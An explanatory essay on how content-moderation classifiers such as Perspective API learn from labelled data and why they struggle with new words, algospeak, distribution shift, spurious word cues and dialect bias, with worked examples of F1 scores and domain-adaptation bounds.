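# Can content classifiers trained on past labelled data handle new language?

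## What does a content classifier learn from labelled examples?

A content classifier is a computer model that assigns a text a category, such as "hateful", or a score for that category. Social media platforms use classifiers to find hate speech, harassment and threats in posts. News sites use them on reader comments, and AI developers use them on their chatbots' training text and output. The main reason for using them is the volume of text. *The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication* (2023) reports that platforms carry too many messages, too quickly, for a person to review each one, and that all the large platforms use automated systems.

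Most content classifiers learn from labelled data, meaning texts that people have labelled with the answer the model should give. A training procedure adjusts the model until its answers mostly match the labels. This tends to work when new texts resemble the old ones. But users coin insults, give old words new senses and misspell words to get past filters, and researchers have argued for years about whether a model trained on past examples can classify this new language correctly.

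The best-known content classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for the "toxicity" of a short text. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study the classifier. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, some from the comment systems of the New York Times and Vox Media.

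### From ratings to a decision

Work on a classifier starts with a guideline, a set of instructions on which texts belong in the category. Raters then read each text and give it the label they think the guideline calls for. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) lists 17 datasets of abusive language, of which seven relied on experts, six on crowds recruited online and two on a mixture. The categories also vary. One well-known dataset has labels for racism and sexism, another has labels for hate speech and offensive language, and a third, which Jigsaw released for a public competition, has six labels, including "toxic" and "identity hate".

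A classifier learns from how raters apply a guideline, so small differences in its wording matter. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, which means a comment has to meet both conditions. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the raters' instructions let them apply the label if either condition held, so the model learned a looser rule than the public definition.

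The next step is to fit the model to the labelled texts. A model contains adjustable numbers, from a few thousand to many billions, which determine the score it gives to any text. The training procedure feeds in a labelled text, compares the model's score with the label, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this many times across the whole collection. Yin and Zubiaga describe the purpose as learning the real relationship between the features of a text and the right answer, so that the model also works on texts nobody has labelled. But the procedure only measures agreement with the raters on the training texts, and a model can reach high agreement in more than one way.

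After training, the model's numbers stay fixed until someone trains it again. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, partly because slurs and coded language change, but it gave users no version numbers to tell the models apart. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers used a later version to rescore the same standard collection of test prompts, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way.

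To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.7, above which the platform hides a comment or sends it to a moderator. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also more innocent remarks. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's toxicity scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, and few real comment sections have such a high proportion. A score of 0.7 does not mean that a comment is 70% toxic or that seven in ten raters would object to it. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers mostly picked thresholds study by study and often did not report them.

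Perspective receives only a sentence or short passage, with no record of who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. It therefore gives an insult the same score whether it comes from a friend or a stranger.

### Measuring the result

Developers usually set aside part of the labelled collection as a held-out test set and train the model on the rest. They then run the model on the test set and count how often its labels match the raters' labels.

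Suppose the test set has 1,000 posts, and raters marked 100 of them as hateful. The classifier flags 80 posts, of which 60 are among the raters' 100. Precision is the share of flagged texts that deserved it, here 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of deserving texts that the classifier flagged, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

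This gives an F1 of 0.67. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so flagging everything cannot produce a good F1. Macro F1 repeats the calculation for each class and averages the results. F1 is 0.97 for the "not hateful" class, where the classifier was right about 880 of the 920 posts it left unflagged, so macro F1 is about 0.82.

Researchers prefer macro F1 to plain accuracy because hateful posts are usually a minority. The classifier in the example is 94% accurate, but a model that never flags anything would be 90% accurate on the same posts. That model's macro F1 would be only 0.47.

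Precision also depends heavily on how common hateful posts are. If the same classifier were used on a site where only 1 post in 100 is hateful, and it made mistakes at the same rates, then in 10,000 posts it would catch 60 of the 100 hateful ones and wrongly flag about 220 harmless ones. Precision would fall from 0.75 to roughly 0.21, even though neither the model nor the words people use had changed.

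A model can also score low on a test because the test's labels describe something other than what the model learned. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of political incivility. F1 did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. The rudeness that Perspective learned to detect overlaps with political incivility, but evidently not enough for its scores to be used as a measure of incivility.

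Relying on a good score from a held-out test set means assuming, as Yin and Zubiaga spell out, that the training texts, the test texts and all future texts come from the same distribution. Texts from one collection tend to share a platform, a period, a set of search terms and a group of raters. If next year's posts differ in any of these respects, which researchers call distribution shift, the test score no longer measures how well the classifier will do on them.

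### Four families of classifier

The oldest method is the word list. A program checks each text for prohibited words and blocks or flags any text that contains one. The program doesn't learn from examples, so a new insult gets through until somebody adds it to the list. Yin and Zubiaga judge that keyword filters can deal with profanity but miss the nuance in how people express hate. But word lists are entirely predictable, and anyone can see why one flagged a post.

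Word-weight models were the first family in wide use to learn from labels. The model holds one number, a weight, for each word in its training data, plus a constant called the bias. To score a text it adds the bias to the weights of the words present, giving a sum z, and squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Logistic regression starts by giving every word a weight of zero. For each labelled text, it subtracts the current score from the label (1 for hateful, 0 for harmless) and adds a small fraction of the difference to the weight of every word in that text. The weights of words that appear mostly in hateful texts increase. Words that appear equally in both kinds of text, such as "I" or "are", have weights that rise and fall during training and end near zero.

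A toy classifier might learn a bias of −2, a weight of +2.5 for "hate", a weight of +1 for a certain group's name, and a weight of 0 for everything else. The group's name has a positive weight only because, in the imaginary training data, people mentioned the group more often in hateful posts than in harmless ones.

| Text | Sum z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I hate [group] | −2 + 2.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
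| I don't hate [group] | −2 + 2.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| [group] are [invented insult] | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags the first two sentences and passes the third. It gives the denial the same score as the attack because "don't" has no weight and the sum ignores word order. The invented insult in the third sentence also adds nothing to the score, because the word never occurred in training and so no label ever changed its weight. That sentence's score of 0.27 comes entirely from the bias and the group's name. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would flag the insult, but it would also flag "[group] are my neighbours", which has the same score.

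Many practical word-weight models assign weights to n-grams, which are short runs of words or characters. This means "don't hate" can have its own weight, and a misspelled slur can share fragments with the correct spelling. Yin and Zubiaga's review includes several of these models, and they performed better than neural networks on some combinations of datasets.

Fine-tuned pretrained models came next. In pretraining, a model learns from large amounts of unlabelled text. BERT, a language model from Google researchers, does this by predicting hidden words, which gives it some information about what words mean before it is trained on any labelled examples. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled data for one task, such as detecting hate speech. BERT computes its representation of each word from the words around it, so it can represent "hate" after "don't" differently from "hate"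 alone. By the time Yin and Zubiaga wrote, BERT and its variants were the state of the art and led the field's public competitions.

The newest classifiers are large language models that work from a policy prompt. The operator gives the model a post and a written set of rules, and asks whether the post breaks them. This can work without labelled examples of hate speech, and the operator can change the policy by editing the rules instead of relabelling a dataset. Some developers also train language models specifically to label text as safe or unsafe, and these guard models fall between training on labelled examples and prompting with a policy. Iyer (2024), in *Transcript*, reports a talk in favour of moderating with language models by Dave Willner, formerly head of trust and safety at OpenAI. He thinks the models have a low bar to clear because people are "bad at content moderation".

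The market has been moving towards this last family. In *AI Snake Oil: Separating Hype from Reality*, the journalist Hendrix (2024) remarked on the number of vendors offering language-model tools at that year's TrustCon, a conference for people who work in moderation. Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. One reason Jigsaw gives in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* is that AI has advanced and "there is now less demand for a standalone tool". Jigsaw is offering no direct help with migration. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, one user asked in response to the news whether everyone could just switch to general language models, and another replied that they could.

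The use of automated moderation itself no longer seems to be in question. In April 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the automated moderation that platforms were adopting during the pandemic must be temporary. York and McSherry (2026), writing for the same organisation, acknowledge in their title that *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

### The sceptical argument

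Many critics doubt that any of this can keep up with living language. Their case, in its barest form, has three steps:

1. Past labels fix a classifier's behaviour.
2. Those labels do not cover novel language.
3. So nobody should trust the classifier's output on novel language.

The invented insult in the toy model fits the pattern exactly. The published versions are more specific and do not all address the same concern.

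*Mixed Messages?* (2018) is an early and influential account of the limits of text classifiers, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties organisation. In it, Duarte, Llanso and Loup warned policymakers against assuming that software could do at scale the nuanced analysis that people do on a small scale. They wrote that text classifiers work best in the specific domain they were trained for and may be less reliable elsewhere. Classifiers are also likely to be less accurate for minority groups whose speech is scarce in the training data. They need a clear definition of what to detect, which policy debates seldom supply. Published studies showed problems both with accuracy and with getting raters to agree, and text filters "remain easy to evade". CDT concluded that people must go on reviewing flagged content. Such review protects users whose posts the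 software wrongly flags, but it doesn't catch hateful posts that the software misses. CDT was assessing the tools in use before BERT and its successors took over the field.

New America, a think tank in Washington, says that classifiers are unreliable across cultures and contexts because researchers have not managed to build datasets comprehensive enough for the variety and fluidity of human expression. Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek (2023), in *Ethical scaling for content moderation*, say that existing machine learning methods face severe limits in keeping pace with hateful language, "let alone" getting ahead of it. They draw on a project called AI4Dignity, and some of their evidence concerns ambiguity in the labelling itself; if they are right, past labels are unreliable even for old language.

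The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, probably the best-known sceptics, still accept that a model can learn an existing policy from labelled examples. In *A sneak peek into the book*, a post they wrote before their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) came out, they ask why Facebook cannot train a model on the millions of decisions its moderators have already made. One obstacle they name is that AI is bad at nuance and context. The deeper one is that a model cannot make policy. They say AI can learn where a line is once moderators have labelled thousands of examples on either side of it, but new cases keep arising that test where the line should be, and settling those takes a judgement about values.

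In an interview with Hendrix, Narayanan said that the limits he and Kapoor found "were not about how well the technology works". He gave the example of the Vietnam War photograph of a girl burned by napalm, which Facebook took down, causing a public outcry. Facebook's policy staff had discussed the image, decided not to allow it, and put it in the moderators' training materials. Many people, including Narayanan, had wrongly supposed that a clumsy classifier or moderator mistook it for ordinary nudity. Kapoor expects AI to do more of the detection work over time, and both think that much of the moderators' current work can be automated.

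Kapoor also told Hendrix that communities that discuss eating disorders have invented slang to get round the platforms' restrictions. Narayanan added that new types of speech will constantly test whatever policy a company has written. This is one reason he wants people to keep reading posts day to day, because somebody has to notice new grey areas before anyone can write rules for them. CDT's concern about new language is mostly that the software may not recognise it. Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with posts for which no right answer exists until a person decides on one, so collecting more old labels would not provide the answer.

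## In what ways can language be new to a classifier?

The clearest case of new language is a word that no rater has labelled, like the invented insult in the toy model. But classifiers also misclassify posts made entirely of old words, and sometimes posts identical to ones in their training data. Oxford Languages' *Word of the Year 2018* (2018), a dictionary publisher's shortlist of words that became prominent that year, has mild examples of several such cases.

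### Eight kinds of novelty

"Techlash", a blend of "technology" and "backlash", is a new word. It seems to come from the title of a November 2013 Economist article.

"Cakeism" is a new form of an old word. British writers built it from "cake" to mock the idea that Britain could leave the European Union and keep all the benefits of membership. Misspellings such as "coc@!ne" are new forms too.

"Gammon", an old word for a kind of ham, has gained a new sense. On the night of the British general election in June 2017, the children's author Ben Davis tweeted pictures of nine men from the audience of a BBC debate programme and called them "this Great Wall of gammon". By May 2018 the word was a common insult for older white men who go red in the face over politics.

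The ham sense survived, and this seems to be typical. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) filtered more than 20,000 candidate words down to 19 that have both harmless and derogatory senses. "Snowflake", for example, is a political insult but still also means a flake of snow, so a classifier can't treat it as always harmless or always derogatory.

A word can also become more positive or negative while still referring to the same people. "Queer" was an insult for gay people for decades, but many of them now use it with pride to describe themselves. Other words become more negative. A woman named Alana coined "incel", short for "involuntary celibate", for a website where lonely people could find support, and violent misogynists later took the word over.

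Familiar words can form a new combination. Some people write "the opposite of love" when they mean "hate". The toy classifier has a weight of zero for each word in that phrase, so it gives "I feel the opposite of love for [group]" a score of 0.27, compared with 0.82 for "I hate [group]".

Familiar insults may be used against a new target or about a new topic. Oxford Languages reports that use of "overtourism" rose sharply during 2017, amid mass protests in Europe. A classifier trained on abuse of religious groups may have had no labelled examples of hostility to tourists.

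A classifier can make mistakes when it is moved to a new community or dialect, even if no one has coined any new words. For example, "I'll destroy you next round" is banter on a gaming forum but could be read as a threat in the comments on a news article.

Finally, the rule may be new. Suppose a forum that used to ban only slurs decides to ban all personal insults. Its users still write the same way, but many of the old labels are now wrong.

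### Algospeak

Some new language exists because of classifiers. In algospeak, users respell or replace words to avoid automated moderation, real or suspected. TikTok users, for example, write "seggs" for "sex" and "unalive" for "kill". Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Surface Forms* that users can replace a codeword once it becomes recognisable, so a detector built on a fixed list struggles with the replacement.

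Firoozfar and colleagues sort coded wording into 11 classes by how a reader recovers the meaning. Besides respelling, people use sound-alikes, abbreviations, ciphers, roundabout descriptions, metaphors, emoji and words from other languages, and they combine these methods. For example, TikTok's search returns nothing for "pornstar", but one creator conveyed the same idea with three emoji.

Two annotators labelled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky according to whether they contained coded wording. About 45% did, but this isn't the rate on either platform because the researchers collected part of the sample by searching for likely codewords. To see how well software could detect coded wording, they trained a logistic regression on some of the labelled posts and tested it on posts gathered with different keywords. It was 68% accurate, compared with about 55% for answering "no coded wording"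 every time.

The language model GPT-5.4 reached 78.5% with four examples in its prompt. Adding descriptions of all 11 classes to the prompt raised this to 84.3%, while adding an older and narrower taxonomy lowered it to 76.6%. The comparison with logistic regression is not quite fair, because the researchers kept the test keywords out of the logistic regression's training data, but GPT-5.4's pretraining text may well have contained them.

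Much algospeak is harmless or supportive, so detecting coded wording is not the same as detecting harm. In the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), the linguist Kendra Calhoun says that TikTok users of all backgrounds censor their own wording, but that those most afraid of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. A large share of the examples in her study came from Black, transgender or queer creators. TikTok publishes no statistics showing how often its moderation suppresses these creators.

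People who share safety advice about drugs also use algospeak. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* describes this as resistance to moderation that users consider unjust, but warns that masked advice can become unclear, or so hard to find that it never reaches its audience. *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* reports that a search for one algospeak term on Tellmi, a mental health platform with human moderators, led to harmless posts that the moderators had accepted. Algospeak also appears in film summaries. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao used AI to look for altered words in the captions of over 200,000 movie-recap videos from 96 YouTube channels, most of which also have a large following on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

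Supportive and harmful uses of coded language can overlap. *Digital mental health and hidden support*, which looks at self-injury communities on TikTok, notes that people build solidarity by sharing their struggles, but that some of the same kind of content can reinforce self-injury. Some codewords are plainly hostile. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Uncovering Coded Antisemitism Online Takes Both Human Expertise and AI Automation*, researchers at American University warn that coded hate speech can get past moderators and recruit people who would balk at open slurs. A rule that flags every odd spelling would therefore catch some hate speech, but also take down sex education and requests for help.

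### How a tokeniser splits an unseen word

A word-weight model that uses whole words ignores "seggs" if the word never occurred in training. BERT and later language models can still process it, because a subword tokeniser first splits words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's tokeniser takes the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the remainder. The vocabulary includes single letters, so the tokeniser can split almost any string.

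Take a toy vocabulary that contains "cake", "ism", "tech", "lash", "un", "alive", "sex", "se", "gg", "gammon" and all the single letters.

| Word | Pieces | What the pieces suggest |
|---|---|---|
| cakeism | cake + ism | A doctrine about cake |
| unalive | un + alive | Not alive, which is close |
| techlash | tech + lash | Technology and whipping |
| seggs | se + gg + s | Nothing |
| gammon | gammon | Ham |

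Each piece has a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in pretraining from the words and sentences containing that piece. The model then adjusts these vectors according to the surrounding words. The model can represent "unalive" well because the word's parts add up to its meaning. "Techlash" loses its link to "backlash" because the blend dropped "back" and the tokeniser retains only the spelling. "Seggs" sounds like "sex" when read aloud, but the tokeniser keeps "sex" as a single piece and splits "seggs" into three others. What the model learned about "sex" therefore doesn't carry over through the spelling, and the meaning can come only from the rest of the sentence.

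The split also removes a useful warning. With a word-weight model, an operator can count the words in a post that are missing from the model's list and distrust the score when there are many. A subword model receives only pieces already in its vocabulary, so there are no missing words to count. "Gammon" is the hardest case to notice because the tokeniser doesn't split it.

### What changes, in formal terms

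Researchers describe distribution shift with three quantities. P(x) is how often each text x occurs, and P(y) is how common each label y is. P(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is how likely a text x is to deserve a label y. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed standard definitions because earlier papers had used the same names for different things.

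In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same, so the classifier sees different texts but the correct label for any given text does not change. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same text should get a different label. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest of the standard types.

In prior probability shift, the proportion of posts in each class, P(y), changes, but what the posts in each class look like does not. The earlier example, in which precision fell from 0.75 to 0.21 on a site with less hate, was a shift of this type. This shift also changes how strongly a phrase indicates that a post is hateful. Suppose a phrase occurs in 10% of hateful posts and 1% of harmless ones. If half of all posts are hateful, about 91% of the posts with that phrase are hateful. If only 1% of all posts are hateful, the figure is about 9%. The best guess about a post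 with that phrase therefore changes from hateful to harmless, even though no individual post's label has changed.

The eight kinds of novelty map onto these quantities roughly as follows.

| What is new | Which texts occur, P(x) | How common each label is, P(y) | The right label for a given text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Changes | Little change | Same |
| Form | Changes | Little change | Same |
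| Sense | Changes | May change | Changes |
| Polarity | May change | May change | Changes |
| Combination | Changes | Little change | Same |
| Target or topic | Changes | Often changes | Same |
| Community or dialect | Changes | Often changes | Often changes |
| Rule | Same | Changes | Changes |

A new word counts as a change in P(x) only, because the text is new and no old label contradicts the right one. "Gammon" is a less clear case, because it led to new posts, such as jokes about walls of gammon, and also changed the meaning of some older phrases. Moreno-Torres and colleagues say that researchers usually leave out cases where P(x) and P(y|x) change together, because these are rarer and currently look impossible to solve. Such cases may not be rare on social media, since a word with a new sense will usually change both.

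### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on how badly a classifier trained on old texts can do on new ones. Leaving out a correction for the finite number of texts in any sample, it is:

error on new texts ≤ error on old texts + ½d + λ

The error on old texts is the ordinary test error, the share of old texts that the classifier gets wrong.

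The quantity d measures how different the two collections are. Any two classifiers from a given family, such as all possible word-weight models, disagree at some rate on the old texts and at some rate on the new texts. The largest gap between these two rates for any pair in the family, multiplied by two, is d. Disagreement matters because old labels cannot help to choose between two classifiers that agree on every old text. For instance, two models that differ only in their weight for "techlash" never disagree on posts from 2012, so those posts cannot show which model is right about posts from 2018.

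Estimating d requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues mix old and new texts, mark each with the collection it came from, and train a classifier to tell the collections apart. If it does no better than chance, d is close to 0. If it separates them perfectly, d reaches its maximum of 2, and the bound becomes useless because ½d alone allows an error of 100%.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single classifier in the family could achieve, adding its error on the old texts to its error on the new texts. If a classifier's error on the old texts is 5%, ½d is 10% and λ is 4%, its error on the new texts is at most 19% and may be much lower.

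Suppose a platform bans insults, and in 2016 people post "What a gammon!" only under pictures of a roast, so raters label it harmless. By 2018, people post it only under pictures of politicians, as an insult. A classifier that receives only the text has to give the same answer in both years, so it is right about every copy from one year and wrong about every copy from the other. Its error rates for the two years add up to 100% whichever answer it gives, so λ is 1 for these posts. But d is 0, because the texts are identical and no classifier could tell the two years apart.

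More realistically, perhaps 30% of the copies from 2018 are still about ham. The best single classifier for both years then labels every copy "harmless", and λ is 0.7. A classifier trained only on the 2018 labels would label every copy "insult" and be wrong on 30% of that year's copies. New labels help a good deal, but to remove the remaining error the classifier would need the picture or the conversation around the post.

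Many posts contain more clues than this one. Oxford Languages points out that "a gammon", with the article, is unusual when the word means ham, while a mention of fried eggs suggests ham. A classifier trained on labels from both years could use such clues, so the contradiction affects only identical texts, which may be a tiny share of the total. If "What a gammon!" made up one post in 10,000 in each year, it would add at most 0.0001 to λ for the whole platform. An operator could have a very low error bound even if the classifier is wrong about every new use of the word.

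λ can also be large because the family of classifiers is too limited. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if both collections follow the same labelling rule and the family can express that rule. The toy classifier cannot distinguish "I hate [group]" from "I don't hate [group]", so its family has a λ above zero even if the language never changes. A more capable model would fix this, but it would not help with "What a gammon!"

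Ben-David and colleagues expected the difference between old and new labelling rules to be small in practice. They had in mind tasks like identifying parts of speech or telling positive reviews from negative ones, where the answer depends on general properties of language. That expectation seems much less likely to hold for moderation, where a company can quickly rewrite the rule.

### Unlabelled text or new judgements?

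Developers can easily collect unlabelled posts as soon as people write them, and several methods use these posts to reduce d. *UDALM* (2021) adapts a model by training it on unlabelled text with language modelling, the same kind of prediction exercise used in pretraining. It also describes domain adversarial training, in which a model learns features that keep the error on old texts low while making old and new texts look alike.

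This kind of training should help most with new words, new forms and new combinations. A model trained on enough posts can learn that "techlash" occurs near the names of technology companies and that "seggs" occurs where "sex" would fit. It can also learn how words are used in a dialect, or what people say about an unfamiliar topic. Unlabelled text can reveal new senses too. For example, posts containing "gammon" began to mention politicians as well as food. But the mix of text matters. Franzese and colleagues warn that language models trained mostly on recent web text tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been offensive, and to miss their older neutral senses.

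λ depends on the right answers for the new texts, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) observes that measuring this part of such bounds usually takes some labelled data from the new collection. Even the proportion of hateful posts can't be estimated from unlabelled texts without further assumptions. Tasche (2023) explains that many different combinations of texts and labels produce the same unlabelled texts, so the texts alone can't show which combination is true. An operator who assumes that only P(y) has changed can estimate the new proportion, but needs a basis for that assumption other than the unlabelled texts.

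People have to judge reclaimed words, banter in an unfamiliar community and new senses, even after a model has learned how everyone uses them. People who understood the word "gammon" still disagreed about it. According to Prospect's *The gammon wars*, some called it racist and others called it classist, while those who used it said it merely described an angry man's skin accurately. A platform that bans racist insults has to decide whether the word is one before its raters can label posts that use it. When a platform adds a rule, unlabelled text doesn't help, because posts from the day before and the day after may be identical. The operator has to relabel old examples or give the classifier the new rule in writing.

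## Why do classifiers rely on particular words, and why does that make them easy to fool?

Relabelling old examples helps only if the classifier then learns what made raters choose each label. It may instead learn a surface cue, a word or other feature that tended to appear with a label in the training data but isn't the reason the label is right. A classifier that treats "football" as a sign of abuse, for example, can still do well on a held-out test set, because the test posts come from the same collection and contain the same cue.

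### How sampling creates surface cues

Many surface cues come from the way researchers collect posts. By one estimate, only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so raters would have to read roughly 33,000 to a million randomly chosen tweets to find 1,000 abusive ones. Researchers therefore search for words, topics or authors they expect to yield more abuse.

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) trained the same simple classifier on each of six datasets, none of which was a purely random sample. The dataset researchers used most, by Waseem and Hovy, had 16,165 tweets labelled for racism and sexism. Fewer than half of its abusive tweets contained a word from a list of abusive words, and abuse without such words is usually hard for classifiers to detect. Yet the classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.80 on this dataset, compared with 0.72 on another where the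 abuse was more explicit.

The high score seems to have come from the sampling. Waseem and Hovy's search terms had brought in many sexist tweets about women as football commentators. The four words most strongly associated with abuse in their dataset were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In a dataset closer to a random sample of Twitter, the top ten were all swear words, insults or slurs.

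Wiegand and colleagues then ran the classifier on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and judged that at most 5% were.

They also removed 25 topic words, about 0.2% of the vocabulary, from the original dataset and retrained the classifier. Macro F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 0.76. The dataset probably contains more such cues, because the researchers looked for topic words only among the 100 words most strongly linked to abuse.

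The choice of authors can have the same effect. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in this dataset, and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could score well by recognising one person's style and favourite subjects, which would be useless for finding racism by anyone else.

Classifiers can also use the names of groups as surface cues. In another of the six datasets, nearly 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts, although only 14% of all posts were abusive.

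Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw found this problem in their own classifier, which they trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages (*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, 2017). Early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 10% of comments were toxic, as in their test set, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The training data had too few harmless uses of the word for the model to learn that it can appear in either kind of comment.

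To measure the problem, they inserted identity terms into templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]", producing 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Sentences from the same template differ only in the identity term, so the classifier should make errors at the same rate for every term, but the false alarm rates varied widely.

### Raters and dialect

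A random sample can still produce surface cues if raters misread some of the posts. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied this for African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many but not all African Americans and by some other people. They used a program to estimate, from each tweet's words, how likely it was to be in AAE, and applied it to two datasets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. The estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller dataset and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one.

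Classifiers trained on these datasets reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the smaller dataset flagged 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' comparison dialect. The other classifier flagged 26% of inoffensive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. The researchers counted errors against the raters' labels, so these rates exclude any harmless AAE tweets that raters had mislabelled.

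The difference did not show in overall accuracy. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset was 94% accurate on AAE tweets and 88% accurate on white-aligned ones. It could be this accurate on AAE tweets only because raters had labelled very few of them inoffensive. The classifier wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive AAE tweets but misclassified under 6% of all AAE tweets, so at most about one in eight can have been labelled inoffensive.

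Sap and colleagues also ran a small experiment on raters, collecting labels for 1,351 tweets from three groups of online workers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet answered that an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The figure was 33.1% for those who also saw the dialect and 30.1% for those told to consider race.

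The experiment shows that the label depends on what raters know about the author, but it doesn't show which label is right. About 75% of the raters described themselves as white, and the researchers acknowledge that some raters may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Reclaimed slurs are even harder to classify. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) discusses a variant of the n-word, ending in "-a", that African Americans typically use innocuously. Some researchers had counted this variant as hateful, which leads to many false alarms. Counting it as harmless would avoid those but would not settle how to label the word when outsiders use it. A classifier that receives only the text cannot determine who is using the word.

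### A statistical test for surface cues

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a way to find surface cues by counting. They assume that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should indicate the answer. For example, "amazing" is common in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader would not decide from that word alone. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

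The test measures how far a word departs from this ideal:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of posts that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those posts labelled "hateful", and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. In a balanced dataset, where half the posts are hateful, p₀ is 0.5.

Suppose a word appears in 200 posts and raters labelled 170 of them hateful. Then p̂ is 0.85, the numerator is 0.35, and the denominator is √(0.25 / 200), or about 0.035. This gives a z of about 9.9, so the share labelled hateful is almost ten standard errors above the 0.5 expected by chance.

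A dataset has thousands of words, so a few will have a high z by luck. Gardner and colleagues correct for this by requiring a higher z, about 5 for a vocabulary of 28,000 words. The word in the example easily exceeds that. A model trained to match the labels will tend to use the word, whether or not it has anything to do with hatred, because doing so reduces the model's error on the training posts.

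The strength of the evidence also depends on how common a word is. If a word appears in 100 posts, about 75% of them would have to be hateful for z to reach 5, but if it appears in 10,000 posts, 52.5% would be enough. Very ordinary words can therefore become cues. In a dataset for classifying how two sentences relate, the two words with the highest z for the label "neutral" were "for" and "to".

The same formula works for unbalanced datasets if p₀ is the overall share of abusive posts. For the 256 mentions of "Jew" described earlier, with p₀ at 0.143 and p̂ at almost 0.8, z is about 30.

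A word with a high z may still be a good basis for a decision. A slur would have a high z, but so would "football" in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, so a person still has to judge which words are good evidence of abuse. Gardner and colleagues accept that exploiting a word like "amazing" is useful if the only aim is to classify film reviews accurately. The same is true for a content classifier, as long as the correlation continues to hold in the posts it classifies. "Amazing" will probably still be common in positive reviews next year, but "football" was a poor guide to abuse even in other tweets about football.

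It might seem that enough data would make such accidents disappear. Gardner and colleagues show that this is wrong if the new data come from the same biased process. They imagine a collector who discards a harmless text containing a given word with probability r and draws another in its place. The share of texts with that word that are hateful then settles at:

1 / (2 − r)

When r is 0, the share is one half, as it should be. When r is about 0.82, the share is 85%, as in the worked example. The formula does not include the number of texts, so a dataset ten times as large has the same imbalance. But z grows with the square root of n, so more data of the same kind makes the false pattern more reliable. With 800 posts instead of 200, z would be about 19.8 instead of 9.9.

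### False alarms and misses

A classifier that relies on surface cues will flag harmless posts that contain them and miss hateful posts that don't. In June 2020, for example, YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel for "harmful and dangerous" content, then restored it within 24 hours. YouTube gave no specific reason, but Radić suspected that his talk of black against white was to blame.

In *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) tested whether hate speech classifiers would flag harmless chess comments. They collected 681,995 comments from five YouTube chess channels and ran two classifiers on them, one trained on tweets and the other a BERT model trained on posts from a white supremacist forum. They read 1,000 of the comments that at least one classifier had flagged, and judged that 82.4% were not hate speech, 11.9% were, and the rest were unclear. One of the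 wrongly flagged comments included the words "White's attack on Black is brutal".

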